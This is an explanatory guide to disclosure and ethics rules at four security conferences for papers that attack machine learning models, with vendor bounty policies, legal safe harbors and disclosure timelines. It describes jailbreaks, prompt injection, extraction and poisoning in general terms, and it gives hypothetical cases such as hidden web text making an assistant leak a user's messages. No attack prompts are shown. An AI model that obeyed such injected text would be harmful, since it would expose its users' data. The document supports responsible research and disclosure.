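# Disclosure and ethics rules at security conferences for papers that attack machine learning systems

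## What the four security conferences require

Computer security researchers publish much of their work at conferences rather than in journals. The four leading conferences are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Many of their papers describe attacks, which are ways to break into a product, read its secret data or make it misbehave. A published attack can help criminals as well as defenders, and all four conferences have written ethics rules. A team that has attacked a commercial AI model must use those rules to decide whether and when to tell the company behind the model, and how to address the risks of the work in the paper.

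The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the oldest of the four, began in Oakland in 1980 and holds its 48th edition in Montreal in May 2027. USENIX, an association for computing research, holds its 36th Security Symposium in Denver in August 2027. ACM CCS is the flagship conference of the security interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and meets in The Hague in November 2026. The NDSS Symposium, whose proceedings the Internet Society publishes, focuses on networks and working systems and meets in Seoul in March 2027. Each conference sets its submission rules in a yearly call for papers, so a rule from one edition may not apply to the next.

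### From registration to the camera-ready version

All four conferences run two submission cycles a year, with much the same steps in each. In the first cycle of USENIX Security 2027, authors registered a title, an author list and topics by 18 August 2026 and submitted the paper by 25 August. They had three more days to upload their artifacts, which are the code, data, prompts or models behind a paper's results. Rejections from the first stage of review were sent on 6 October. The remaining authors respond to the reviewers during the rebuttal period, from 5 to 12 November, and learn the decision on 3 December. If their paper is accepted, they submit the final text, called the camera-ready version, by 14 January 2027.

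The reviewers are researchers who together form the program committee. Program chairs lead the committee and make the final decisions. They can also reject a paper without full review (desk rejection) for faults such as a missing required section. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names during review.

The conferences differ in what can happen between review and acceptance. USENIX reviewers may accept a paper on condition that a shepherd, a reviewer who oversees the last edits, approves the changes. CCS has a category for minor revisions. NDSS reviewers may send a promising paper back with a list of tasks, which could in principle include telling a vendor about a flaw. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has no conditional acceptance. Its committee judges what authors have done by the end of the rebuttal period, so a promise to notify somebody after acceptance does little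 to help a paper there.

The organizers of USENIX Security and IEEE S&P expressly allow authors to contact vendors while a paper is under anonymous review. IEEE S&P authors must leave full CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for known vulnerabilities, out of the manuscript because a reviewer could use them to find out who reported the vulnerabilities.

### Coordinated disclosure and attacks on models

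Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw before publishing it, and allowing time for a fix. The vendor here is whoever can fix or limit the flaw: a model developer, a company that deploys the model, or the host of a dataset. The disclosure window is the time between notifying the vendor and making the flaw public. The organizers of CCS and NDSS use an older name for the practice, "responsible disclosure".

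Among the calls for papers, the fullest argument for disclosing a flaw to the responsible party before publication is in USENIX's ethics guidelines for its 2026 symposium. Publishing first leaves users exposed until a fix arrives. Keeping the flaw secret also exposes them, because an adversary may find it independently, and fixes take time to build. USENIX therefore concludes that researchers should start disclosure as early as possible, normally as soon as they discover the flaw. Where many organizations share a flaw, it suggests going through a coordinating body such as CISA, the United States cybersecurity agency.

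An incident at CCS gives authors another reason to report flaws early. In January 2026 the program chairs of ACM CCS announced that intruders had exploited a weakness in HotCRP, the web system the four conferences use to handle submissions, and had downloaded about 500 files that authors had uploaded before the deadline. The intruders did not get the names of authors or reviewers. But if any of those manuscripts described a flaw that had not yet been reported, the intruders had the description before the vendor did.

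Attacks on machine learning models fall into three broad classes here. Jailbreaks and prompt injections both work through a model's input. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, while a prompt injection hides instructions in content the model processes, to make it follow them against the wishes of its user or operator. Extraction uses access to the service to recover a model's parameters, its training data or other users' prompts. Poisoning plants material in training data, or in a source from which the model retrieves, to change the model's behaviour.

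USENIX's 2026 guidance on machine learning submissions lists jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning and model stealing among the attacks in scope, and ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 has a track for the security and privacy of machine learning. Both conferences ask authors for a threat model that describes who the attacker is, what the attacker can reach and how practical the attack would be.

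The passages on disclosure, by contrast, seem to be written for ordinary software and hardware. IEEE S&P gives the examples of a bug in a program and a design weakness in a hardware system, then adds any other vulnerability in a deployed system. It is unclear whether this last category includes a chatbot that sometimes answers requests it should refuse. Open-weight models fit the disclosure rules even less well, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot recall or patch the downloaded copies.

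### How the rules arose

Most of what is known about the origin of these rules comes from *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study for CCS 2026 by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues. They coded 99 calls for papers from the four conferences, the oldest from 1998, and interviewed 20 members of the community, half of them senior members such as former program chairs. They also searched the papers published between 2000 and 2024 for words related to ethics.

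The debate started with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In the 2000s, researchers disagreed on whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets to study them. The first papers to propose ethical standards appeared in 2009, and the discussion led to the 2012 Menlo Report, which sets out four principles for research on information and communication technology: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest.

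The conferences were slow to address research ethics in their calls for papers. USENIX Security added a single sentence on it in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. IEEE S&P's call was the first to cite the Menlo Report, in 2022, ten years after the report was published. Hantke and colleagues infer that the early debate had stayed within a small circle of interested researchers. In those early years, program committees were still small enough to discuss every submission in one room, and two interviewees who had been there recalled that chairs watched for ethical problems without a written procedure.

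People in the field now mention the "Hypocrite Commits" paper, which IEEE S&P accepted for its 2021 edition, more than any other case. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent code changes containing deliberate vulnerabilities to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system. They had not asked the kernel community for consent, and the community objected. This case and a 2015 study of internet censorship, which readers worried might endanger users in repressive countries, extended the debate from studies with human subjects to vulnerability research.

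In 2022 IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up the first research ethics committees, groups of program committee members who examine papers that reviewers have flagged for ethical concerns. The first USENIX committee was half informal, with the chairs asking 15 experienced reviewers to look at whatever came up. Nine of the 20 interviewees named "Hypocrite Commits" when they explained why ethics had become part of reviewing. One senior interviewee partly disagreed, calling the paper "a catalyst" for a change that was coming anyway as society grew more sensitive to ethical issues. Several cited the conferences' size, since submissions have more than doubled since 2020 and informal oversight does not scale. These recollections come from a small sample that includes people who made the decisions, and are not enough to establish how much the scandal over the paper mattered.

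Papers with ethics vocabulary were rare well into the late 2000s. By 2024, they made up 22.3 per cent of papers across the four conferences, ranging from 16.5 per cent at CCS to 28.3 per cent at USENIX Security. Hantke and colleagues treat the count with some caution because it would also rise if the conferences accepted more studies of human users, a subfield in which authors have long written about ethics.

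The strictest phase began with USENIX Security 2025. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) listed new ethics guidelines among the main changes and gave authors an extra page to address them. Every paper now had to include an ethics section, in the body or an appendix, covering risks, safeguards and any contact with vendors. Many authors were unprepared, and some lost their place in the review. For 2026, USENIX kept the requirement and asked for an analysis of everyone the research might affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) cites that rule as the example of a general move towards compulsory ethical analysis.

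In its 2026 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required every author to include an ethics section, as USENIX did, but the section could consist of only the word "None". Hantke and colleagues describe USENIX as the only one of the four conferences to have made ethics sections mandatory, perhaps because the IEEE requirement was much lighter.

Both conferences have loosened the rule for 2027. USENIX's ethics appendix "is no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)", according to its list of changes. IEEE S&P has moved the compulsory statement from the submitted paper to a field in the online form, and asks for the section itself only in the camera-ready version. The USENIX chairs give no explicit reason, but they write that established kinds of research should need little ethical analysis and that effort should go to cases with new or substantial risks. Some people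 Hantke and colleagues interviewed had similarly complained that too many rules would lead authors to merely comply, handing the ethics section to a language model instead of thinking about it.

### The current rules compared

The latest CCS call is still the one for 2026. SSLab's *Conference Deadlines*, a list kept by a systems security laboratory at Sungkyunkwan University and updated on 2 November 2026, gives official dates for CCS 2027 (Atlanta, 11 to 15 October) but only expected submission deadlines, because the organizers had not yet issued a call. The 2026 call appeared on 3 December 2025, six weeks before the first papers were due. If the next call appears equally late, authors who plan to submit in January 2027 will have to do most of their work, including any contact with a vendor, without knowing the rules. The CCS chairs amended the 2026 call between its two cycles, but the rule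 they marked as new gave authors extra days to upload artifacts and did not change the ethics policy. The USENIX call for 2027 is still labeled "preliminary".

| Conference | Ethics text | Duty to notify the vendor | Latest date | Reviewing body | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Compulsory field in the online form; section in the camera-ready version | Yes, for vulnerabilities in deployed systems | Rebuttal deadline; the chairs may allow more time in exceptional situations | Research ethics committee | Reviewers may count missing notification towards rejection |
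| ACM CCS 2026 | Compulsory appendix for papers with potential ethical concerns, including real-world vulnerability analysis | Expected on discovery, under the USENIX Security 2026 policy that CCS follows | No fixed date; authors who have not notified by submission must justify the delay | Track chairs | Desk rejection for a missing appendix; possible rejection for unjustified delay |
| NDSS Symposium 2027 | Optional section | Authors should report, or at least discuss, their disclosure plan for potentially high-impact vulnerabilities | None | Ethics Review Board | Possible rejection if authors fail to address ethical concerns |
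| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged appendix | None in the call itself; the 2026 guidelines serve as a resource | None | Ethics Committee | Possible rejection on ethical grounds |

IEEE S&P has the only fixed date. Its organizers strongly recommend that authors notify vendors before they submit. Authors who have not done so must explain why in the submitted paper and describe their plan, and they then have until the rebuttal deadline to carry it out. Anyone who cannot meet that deadline should write to the chairs as soon as possible. (The organizers speak here of "longer disclosure windows", by which they evidently mean a later notification and not a longer wait between notification and publication.)

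The 2027 call also adds two passages to the 2026 version. Authors who test or exploit live systems they do not own should discuss how they limited harm and disruption, and authors who develop new modes of attack should discuss how others could misuse them. Almost any attack on a commercial model would fall under both passages.

The disclosure requirement at CCS is harder to determine. A paper that analyses real-world vulnerabilities must include the appendix, and the chairs advise authors who are in doubt to add one. But the call mentions disclosure only as an example of a step that reduces harm. The stronger duty comes from the USENIX policy for 2026, which the CCS organizers follow "for detailed guidance on community standards". Under that policy, researchers should disclose a flaw as soon as they discover it unless they have strong and convincing reasons to wait. Those reasons must concern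 the interests of users or the public, so the research team's convenience would not count. A committee may reject a paper whose authors neither notified the vendor before submission nor argued convincingly for delay. The call does not specify how strictly CCS track chairs apply the policy, which they cite as guidance.

The 2026 USENIX policy had the most demanding rules on timing, but the most recent call for papers that adopts it is from another conference. USENIX now only encourages authors to consult the old guidelines for sample ethics sections, frameworks and resources. The 2027 call mentions notifying vendors only once, as something authors may do during review.

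NDSS makes the narrowest request. It covers a "potentially high-impact vulnerability", a term the organizers do not define. A team that has extracted a few memorized sentences from a language model could argue in good faith that the impact is low. The ethics section is optional, but leaving it out is risky because NDSS also requires authors to anticipate and address the negative consequences of their work. If they don't, the committee may reject the paper regardless of its scientific merit.

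Three of the four conferences have a dedicated committee for difficult ethics cases. The USENIX website for 2027 lists an Ethics Committee with its own chair. At IEEE S&P and NDSS, the members come from the program committee. The IEEE S&P committee can only suggest rejection, and the program chairs decide. CCS has left ethics to the chairs of its subject tracks, so machine learning papers go to chairs who know the field.

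### Binding duties and recommendations

The rules are binding only in the sense that a conference can refuse to publish a paper, which is the only penalty the calls set for failing to notify a vendor. At IEEE S&P, authors "are required" to disclose by the rebuttal deadline and must complete the ethics field in the form. CCS requires an appendix for papers on real-world vulnerabilities. IEEE S&P recommends notification before submission, while CCS expects it unless authors can defend not doing so. NDSS uses "should" in its request for a disclosure plan, and authors can satisfy the request by discussing a plan they have not yet carried out. USENIX recommends an appendix on ethics but still requires a separate one on open science, in which authors must list their artifacts and explain why they withhold any.

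Suppose a team discovers a few days before a deadline that a commercial model reveals other users' prompts, and submits its paper without telling anyone. At IEEE S&P, the paper can go forward if the team explains the delay and notifies the company before the rebuttal deadline. Under the CCS 2026 rules, the team would have needed to include an ethics appendix to avoid desk rejection, and to argue in it that waiting served the users. At NDSS, the team should set out a disclosure plan if the leak counts as high-impact. At USENIX Security 2027, staying silent would break no written rule, but the chairs have asked reviewers to judge the ethics of every submission, and many reviewers will remember the previous year's policy.

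None of the calls for papers sets a minimum disclosure window or requires the vendor to have fixed anything before the paper appears. IEEE S&P, USENIX and NDSS all allow authors to post their manuscripts publicly during review. Read literally, the IEEE S&P deadline would therefore allow a team to publish an attack online and notify the vendor weeks later. Doing so may conflict with the organizers' general requirement that researchers avoid gratuitous harm to users, but that requirement sets no deadline for notifying the vendor.

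## Deciding whether a flaw in a model must be reported, and to whom

Authors at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy must notify vendors of any "vulnerability in deployed systems", but the organizers do not define a vulnerability. This is seldom a problem with ordinary software, because a bug is usually a mistake in code that somebody wrote and can correct. It is harder to say whether a language model has a vulnerability when it answers a dangerous question, because the model learns its behaviour from data and no programmer wrote a rule that makes it answer.

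In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) study the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and describe two views of flaws in models. On one view, only the outcome counts, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. On the other, flaws in learned behaviour differ enough from bugs in code to need their own policies. A prompt injection that leaks a customer's files falls under the IEEE S&P rule on either view. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because the attacker requests the output and may be the only person who receives it.

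The organizers say they aim to protect affected users. That aim and the words "deployed systems" suggest these questions for authors: does the flaw affect a live product, is it specific enough to fix, who can fix it, and would reporting it protect anyone?

### Four questions about a flaw

Researchers who attack only a model they trained for the experiment have no vendor to notify. Once a company runs a model in a product, the deployed system may behave differently from the model alone. Filters around the model may stop the attack, but tools may make it worse. For example, a model that follows hidden instructions does little harm until someone gives it access to a mailbox.

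OpenAI (2026) provides useful wording for judging whether a flaw is specific enough to report. Its safety bounty lists the kinds of flaw it accepts, and the company will consider others if they show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An injection that leaks data through one feature fits, since the company can change or close the feature, but the observation that a chatbot sometimes gives in to persistent users does not. The IEEE S&P duty, however, doesn't depend on a complete fix. A developer that cannot remove a weakness may still be able to limit it, for instance by filtering inputs.

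When an application runs on another company's model, it can be hard to tell who is able to fix a flaw. The model's developer has to correct faults in its training, while the application's maker has to correct faults in what the application lets the model read or do. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of fault they have found, and may not know which model the application uses. Piao and colleagues want application companies either to forward such reports or to name the AI services they depend on. Until that is common practice, authors who are unsure would do best to write to both companies. If training data has been poisoned, the dataset's host may be the only party who can remove it.

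The IEEE S&P organizers think notice helps protect users "in nearly every case". This wording fits jailbreaks poorly, because the people in danger may not be users of the product. Someone who gets instructions for a weapon from a chatbot threatens people who have never used it. One reason Google has given for rejecting jailbreak reports is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". The organizers also want authors to notify "other stakeholders", so a reviewer would probably count people who don't use the product too.

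### Three cases

Suppose a team finds that text hidden on a web page makes a commercial assistant send its user's private messages to a stranger. The product is live, the attack route is specific, and users are exposed until the company blocks it, which it can do. The team must report this under the IEEE S&P rule, and silence would be hard to defend at the other three conferences.

If the team instead has a jailbreak for the same assistant, whether they must report it depends on how general the method is and what it makes the assistant do. A developer learns little from a phrase that elicits insults, but a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, reveals a gap in the safeguards. The IEEE S&P rule doesn't distinguish between the two, so authors who decide that their jailbreak is too trivial to report are relying on their own interpretation of the rule.

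Some attacks start on open-weight models, which researchers like partly because nobody can close their account for testing a downloaded copy (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). Reporting a flaw in such a model cannot repair downloaded copies or versions that other people have trained further, which *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes as uncontrolled. The developer can still change the next release, and companies that host the model can add filters.

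If the attack also works on commercial services, each company that runs an affected service needs its own notice, because each can change its own product. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* calls for separate reports to every affected organization. A team that has tried its attack only on downloaded models does not know whether any commercial service is affected. A small test on a service would show whether it is, though the test might break the company's terms of service.

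The hardest case is a weakness in a whole class of models, for which no single company is responsible. Piao and colleagues cite a precedent in which Boucher and colleagues told several vendors that invisible characters in text could mislead their commercial language systems. The vendors responded little, and most did not implement fixes at the time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) list how to handle attacks that transfer across models as an open question, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

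Authors can at least notify the vendors whose products they tested and ask a coordinating body to reach the rest. CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has passed reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, welcome the tool but note that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage.

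### What four large vendors accept

OpenAI runs one public bounty for security flaws and, since March 2026, another for safety flaws. The safety bounty covers prompt injection if an attacker's text can hijack someone else's agent (a system that acts on the user's behalf) at least half the time. It also covers leaks of proprietary information about the model's reasoning. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk, to which researchers must apply. The bounty's announcement gives no other way to report them. A 2024 copy of the company's bounty rules on the Bugcrowd platform directed jailbreaks and other model safety issues to a separate form, because the company did not consider them discrete bugs with direct fixes.

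Anthropic's disclosure policy covers technical flaws in its websites and applications and excludes adversarial testing of its models. But in the same policy, the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks, sent to a user safety mailbox with enough detail to replicate them. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), it also pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that yields detailed information on biological threats. Researchers must apply to the program and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which bars them from revealing any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after a fix. Authors who intend to publish should consider this carefully before joining. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports sent to the mailbox, but its policy doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement for them.

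A third route at Anthropic suits academics better. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may report jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company, and may tell other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the American government reportedly caused access to the model to be suspended days after launch because of its cyber capabilities. They would like the same terms to cover biological and chemical risks.

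Microsoft grades most AI flaws by their consequences. In its published severity classification, a prompt injection that takes another user's data is "critical" if it needs no action by the victim and "important" if it needs a click. Theft of a model's confidential parameters is also critical. Reconstructing training data is important if the data are confidential but low if they are public, as with memorized text from the open web. Extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, does not count as a vulnerability.

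Microsoft does not give severity ratings to harmful content, which is what a jailbreak usually produces. It decides only whether a case is in scope, considering the depth of the model's answer and whether the information is available elsewhere. Its security response centre welcomes submissions on safety and societal harm, except for child sexual abuse material, which has separate reporting routes.

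Google's bug bounty program for AI flaws excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google treats these as content problems and wants people to report them inside the product. A prompt injection that gives access to another user's account might still qualify as an ordinary security flaw, so authors should describe the consequence and ask whether it qualifies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting buttons, which let them flag a response but not explain the method behind it, and they received no acknowledgement.

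These companies are better equipped than most. In the sample of Piao and colleagues, 96 vendors, or 36 per cent, had no disclosure channel, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The policies that did mention them agreed on some attacks much more than on others:

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
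| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

The counts are small and come from policies collected up to August 2025, but they suggest that researchers who study model extraction are more likely to find someone willing to receive their report than researchers who study jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues suspect that vendors take model extraction seriously because it threatens their intellectual property.

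### When a vendor is silent or refuses

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. His report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability discourages companies from answering, since a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them. They cite legal scholarship and OpenAI's lobbying for a bill to limit liability. This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a report for that reason.

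A notification still counts if the vendor never answers, since the IEEE S&P rule does not require a reply. Authors should keep the date, address and text of each report, and try a second route before giving up. A vendor whose own policy omits AI flaws may use a bounty platform that accepts them. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have both added AI categories to their submission forms, though selecting one does not guarantee that the vendor considers the report in scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have sometimes had to go through personal contacts to get a finding to the right team, but few students have such contacts. If these routes fail, authors can turn to a coordinating body. The IEEE S&P chairs also offer to consult with authors about how the policy applies to a submission.

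Piao and colleagues found that companies accept reports of AI flaws most readily when the report describes the security property at stake, such as access to another user's data, and less readily when it uses a term like "jailbreak". Cursor, a code editor company, does not mention AI flaws in its disclosure policy, but it fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. If the flaw has a victim, a refused report is worth resubmitting with the victim and the damage in the first paragraph. The vendors in the sample that explained their exclusions most often cited a lack of demonstrable impact (eight) or said the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five cited results that could not be reproduced reliably.

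Refusals are also common. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google counted over 140 reports on generative AI products. About one in six led to a mitigation, which was close to the rate in its wider bounty program.

If the vendor still denies the flaw, authors have met the IEEE S&P notification requirement. The vendor also has a weaker case if it later asks them to delay publication. Publishing may still be unsafe, because the vendor could be wrong about the risk, and authors remain responsible for what they release.

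### Whether jailbreaks deserve disclosure at all

Some of the resistance to jailbreak reports has a reasonable basis. Jailbreaks are abundant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. If so, reporting one more may do little to stop an attacker, who can use another. Google has argued that eliminating jailbreaks entirely "may be completely infeasible", and Microsoft advised its customers in 2024 to assume that any generative model could be jailbroken. Reports also take staff time to handle. The British agencies support disclosure programs for bypassed safeguards but warn that sorting and managing the reports can be expensive.

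Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a vendor can act on a jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness. They argue that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Government testing gives this some support. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI responded by changing its products and further training its classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, separately found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day, but this is little evidence about jailbreaks because the attacks combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacked agent.

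AISI's testers had deep access to unreleased versions of the systems and stayed in contact with the company. A university team that writes to a general mailbox has neither advantage, and nobody seems to have measured how often such reports lead to a change. Gleave also runs an organization that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how companies treat outside findings. Anthropic's bounty is better evidence that reporting flaws to developers is useful, at least for universal jailbreaks, because a company would be unlikely to pay $35,000 for information it could not use.

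The argument that such flaws are too common to report is persuasive for a single prompt that works on a single question, especially if a search engine would give the same answer. It is much weaker for a new technique, because everyone can learn it once the paper is published, and the vendor can prepare only if it hears beforehand. Researchers who publish an attack normally claim that the technique is new, so they can't easily argue that it is important enough to publish but too ordinary to report. Reporting it has little downside for them unless the vendor objects to the testing itself.

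### Terms of service and legal protection

Researchers who report a jailbreak may be admitting that they broke the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the rules of seven AI companies in 2024 and found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. Companies could close an account without appeal or take legal action. The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works.

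Account closures are the more immediate risk, because a team that loses access cannot finish its experiments or check a fix. Lawsuits are also possible. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorized access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over circumventing technical protections on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that how the first law applies to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. They note that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

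Many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure policy, a promise called a safe harbor. Piao and colleagues found one in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI flaws, compared with 18 per cent of the others. But the promise may not cover people who write jailbreak papers. Anthropic's safe harbor protects research that follows its disclosure policy, which excludes adversarial testing of models. The company alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. A team that emails a jailbreak to Anthropic, as the company invites researchers to do, cannot be sure from the policy that it has legal protection.

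Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, companies would waive claims against good-faith researchers who follow the disclosure rules. The waiver would cover research on any behaviour of the system, not just conventional security flaws, and the company would not be the sole judge of good faith. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or they could give suspended researchers a transparent appeals process, preferably with independent review.

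One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, judged afterwards, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user long before anyone can review the research. The group therefore suggests approval in advance.

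After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety, although the group still found the scope somewhat unclear. A company offering a safe harbor can give up its own civil claims but cannot prevent a prosecution, and generating some kinds of content, particularly images, can be a crime whatever the purpose. In 2022, the United States Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as work on security flaws, so it is unclear whether it covers jailbreaks.

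Authors can reduce the risk by developing an attack on open-weight models and testing the commercial service only as much as the paper's claims require. They can also ask the provider before the experiments whether the planned research fits its policy. Anthropic gives an address for such questions, and a written answer would help the authors if anyone later questioned the testing.

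## Fitting vendor notification into the submission calendar

The conference sets its deadlines months ahead, but authors choose when to notify the vendor and so when the disclosure window opens. If they write late, the paper may appear before the vendor has had time to act, but writing early gives the vendor a chance to change the model before the experiments are finished.

### What authors need to know at each stage

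IEEE S&P and CCS both want authors to notify the vendor before they submit. The report to the vendor needs the product and model version, the test dates and enough evidence for the vendor to reproduce the flaw. A team that fears an early fix can run its essential measurements first, but it shouldn't hold back the report until the paper is finished.

At submission, authors should be able to write down what they told the vendor and when. In the rebuttal, they can answer questions about what has happened since. By then, the committee may know that the vendor has received the report, but often not whether it will fix anything. Authors can describe the outcome in the camera-ready version. Publication ends the disclosure window, whatever the vendor has done.

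The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) has no conditional acceptance, so its organizers tie vendor notification to the rebuttal, which is the authors' last chance to put anything on record before the reviewers decide. At USENIX Security, a shepherd can approve changes until 15 December in the first cycle. S&P authors can still respond to criticism after acceptance, but this can only remove a concern from the meta-review, a short public statement of why the committee accepted the paper and what concerns it had.

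A change to the S&P rebuttal for 2027 could put papers at risk of rejection if their authors notify vendors late. In 2026, authors could discuss new results in the rebuttal if these helped to clarify an open question. The committee now assigns each paper an interactive or a non-interactive rebuttal. Authors face immediate rejection if they include new material in a non-interactive rebuttal or unrequested material in an interactive one. The organizers do not say whether confirming that a vendor has been notified counts as new material. That seems unlikely, since they allow notification until the rebuttal deadline. Authors can reduce the risk by including a dated notification plan in the submission, so that the rebuttal only confirms they followed it, and by asking the chairs beforehand.

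The S&P deadline also doesn't cover every paper, because only those that reach the second round of review get a rebuttal. If a team has postponed notification and the committee rejects its paper in the first round, the conference can no longer require the team to notify the vendor, which may still not know about the vulnerability.

### A worked example: USENIX Security 2027

Suppose a team submits a paper to the first cycle on 25 August 2026 and notifies the developer of a commercial model the same day, offering a 90-day window. Under USENIX's published dates, early rejections go out on day 42, and the rebuttal runs from 5 to 12 November, days 72 to 79. The window ends on 23 November, after the rebuttal has closed and ten days before the decision on 3 December. In the rebuttal, the authors can therefore tell reviewers whether the developer has replied, but perhaps not whether it has fixed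 the flaw. They would have had to notify the developer by 14 August for the window to end by the time the rebuttal closed.

If the committee accepts the paper, the final text is due on 14 January 2027. The window will have closed 52 days earlier, so the authors can report how it ended. USENIX publishes first-cycle papers on its website after that deadline, so the developer will have had at least 142 days' notice before publication.

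Suppose the team waits until 12 November, the last day of the rebuttal, to notify the vendor. The 90 days then end on 10 February 2027, almost four weeks after the final text is due, and the paper could go online in between. The team can avoid this by requesting an embargo by 11 February, which holds the paper until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027. (The banner of the PDF version, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), puts the symposium in April, evidently by mistake, since the text and the embargo rule both give August.) USENIX does not give an exact publication date for first-cycle papers, so authors who wait until February to request an embargo may find their paper already online. They should write to the production office as soon as they have submitted the final text.

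Authors cannot choose when an embargo ends. A team that needs four more weeks must accept a wait of nearly seven months from the final deadline. In the original example, where the authors notify the developer on submission day, an embargo would give the developer 351 days. Such a long delay may be justified for a dangerous flaw that is slow to fix, but it keeps other researchers from working on defences. USENIX lists a deadline for requesting an embargo on second-cycle papers, but it is unclear what one would add, because those papers all appear on 11 August.

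### NDSS and IEEE S&P compared

The fall cycle of the NDSS Symposium moves faster than the USENIX cycle. For IEEE S&P, the second cycle of the previous edition is a completed example, with dates from *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*. The table also shows when disclosure windows would end if they opened on submission day.

| Event | USENIX Security 2027, first cycle | NDSS 2027, fall cycle | IEEE S&P 2026, second cycle |
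|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | 25 August 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 13 November 2025 |
| End of a 45-day window | 9 October | 3 October | 28 December |
| End of a 90-day window | 23 November | 17 November | 11 February 2026 |
| Rebuttal | 5 to 12 November | No dates given | Text due 17 February; discussion until 23 February |
| Decision | 3 December | 4 November | 9 March |
| Camera-ready version | 14 January 2027 | 6 January 2027 | 17 April |
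| Symposium opens | 11 August 2027 | 2027, no date given | 18 May |

At NDSS, the committee decides 13 days before the 90-day window ends. But authors asked for a major revision resubmit by 2 December and can include what the vendor has done.

The S&P calendar worked better for authors who notified the vendor on submission day, because their 90 days ended just before the rebuttal discussion opened, in time to answer reviewers' questions about the outcome. Authors who waited as long as the rule allowed left the vendor much less time. The organizers do not specify whether "the rebuttal deadline" means the date the rebuttal text is due or the end of the discussion, so the earlier date is safer. S&P papers go online immediately after the camera-ready stage, so a team that notified the vendor on 17 February and delivered its camera-ready version on 17 April gave the vendor 59 days. A full 90 days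 would have ended on the day the symposium opened.

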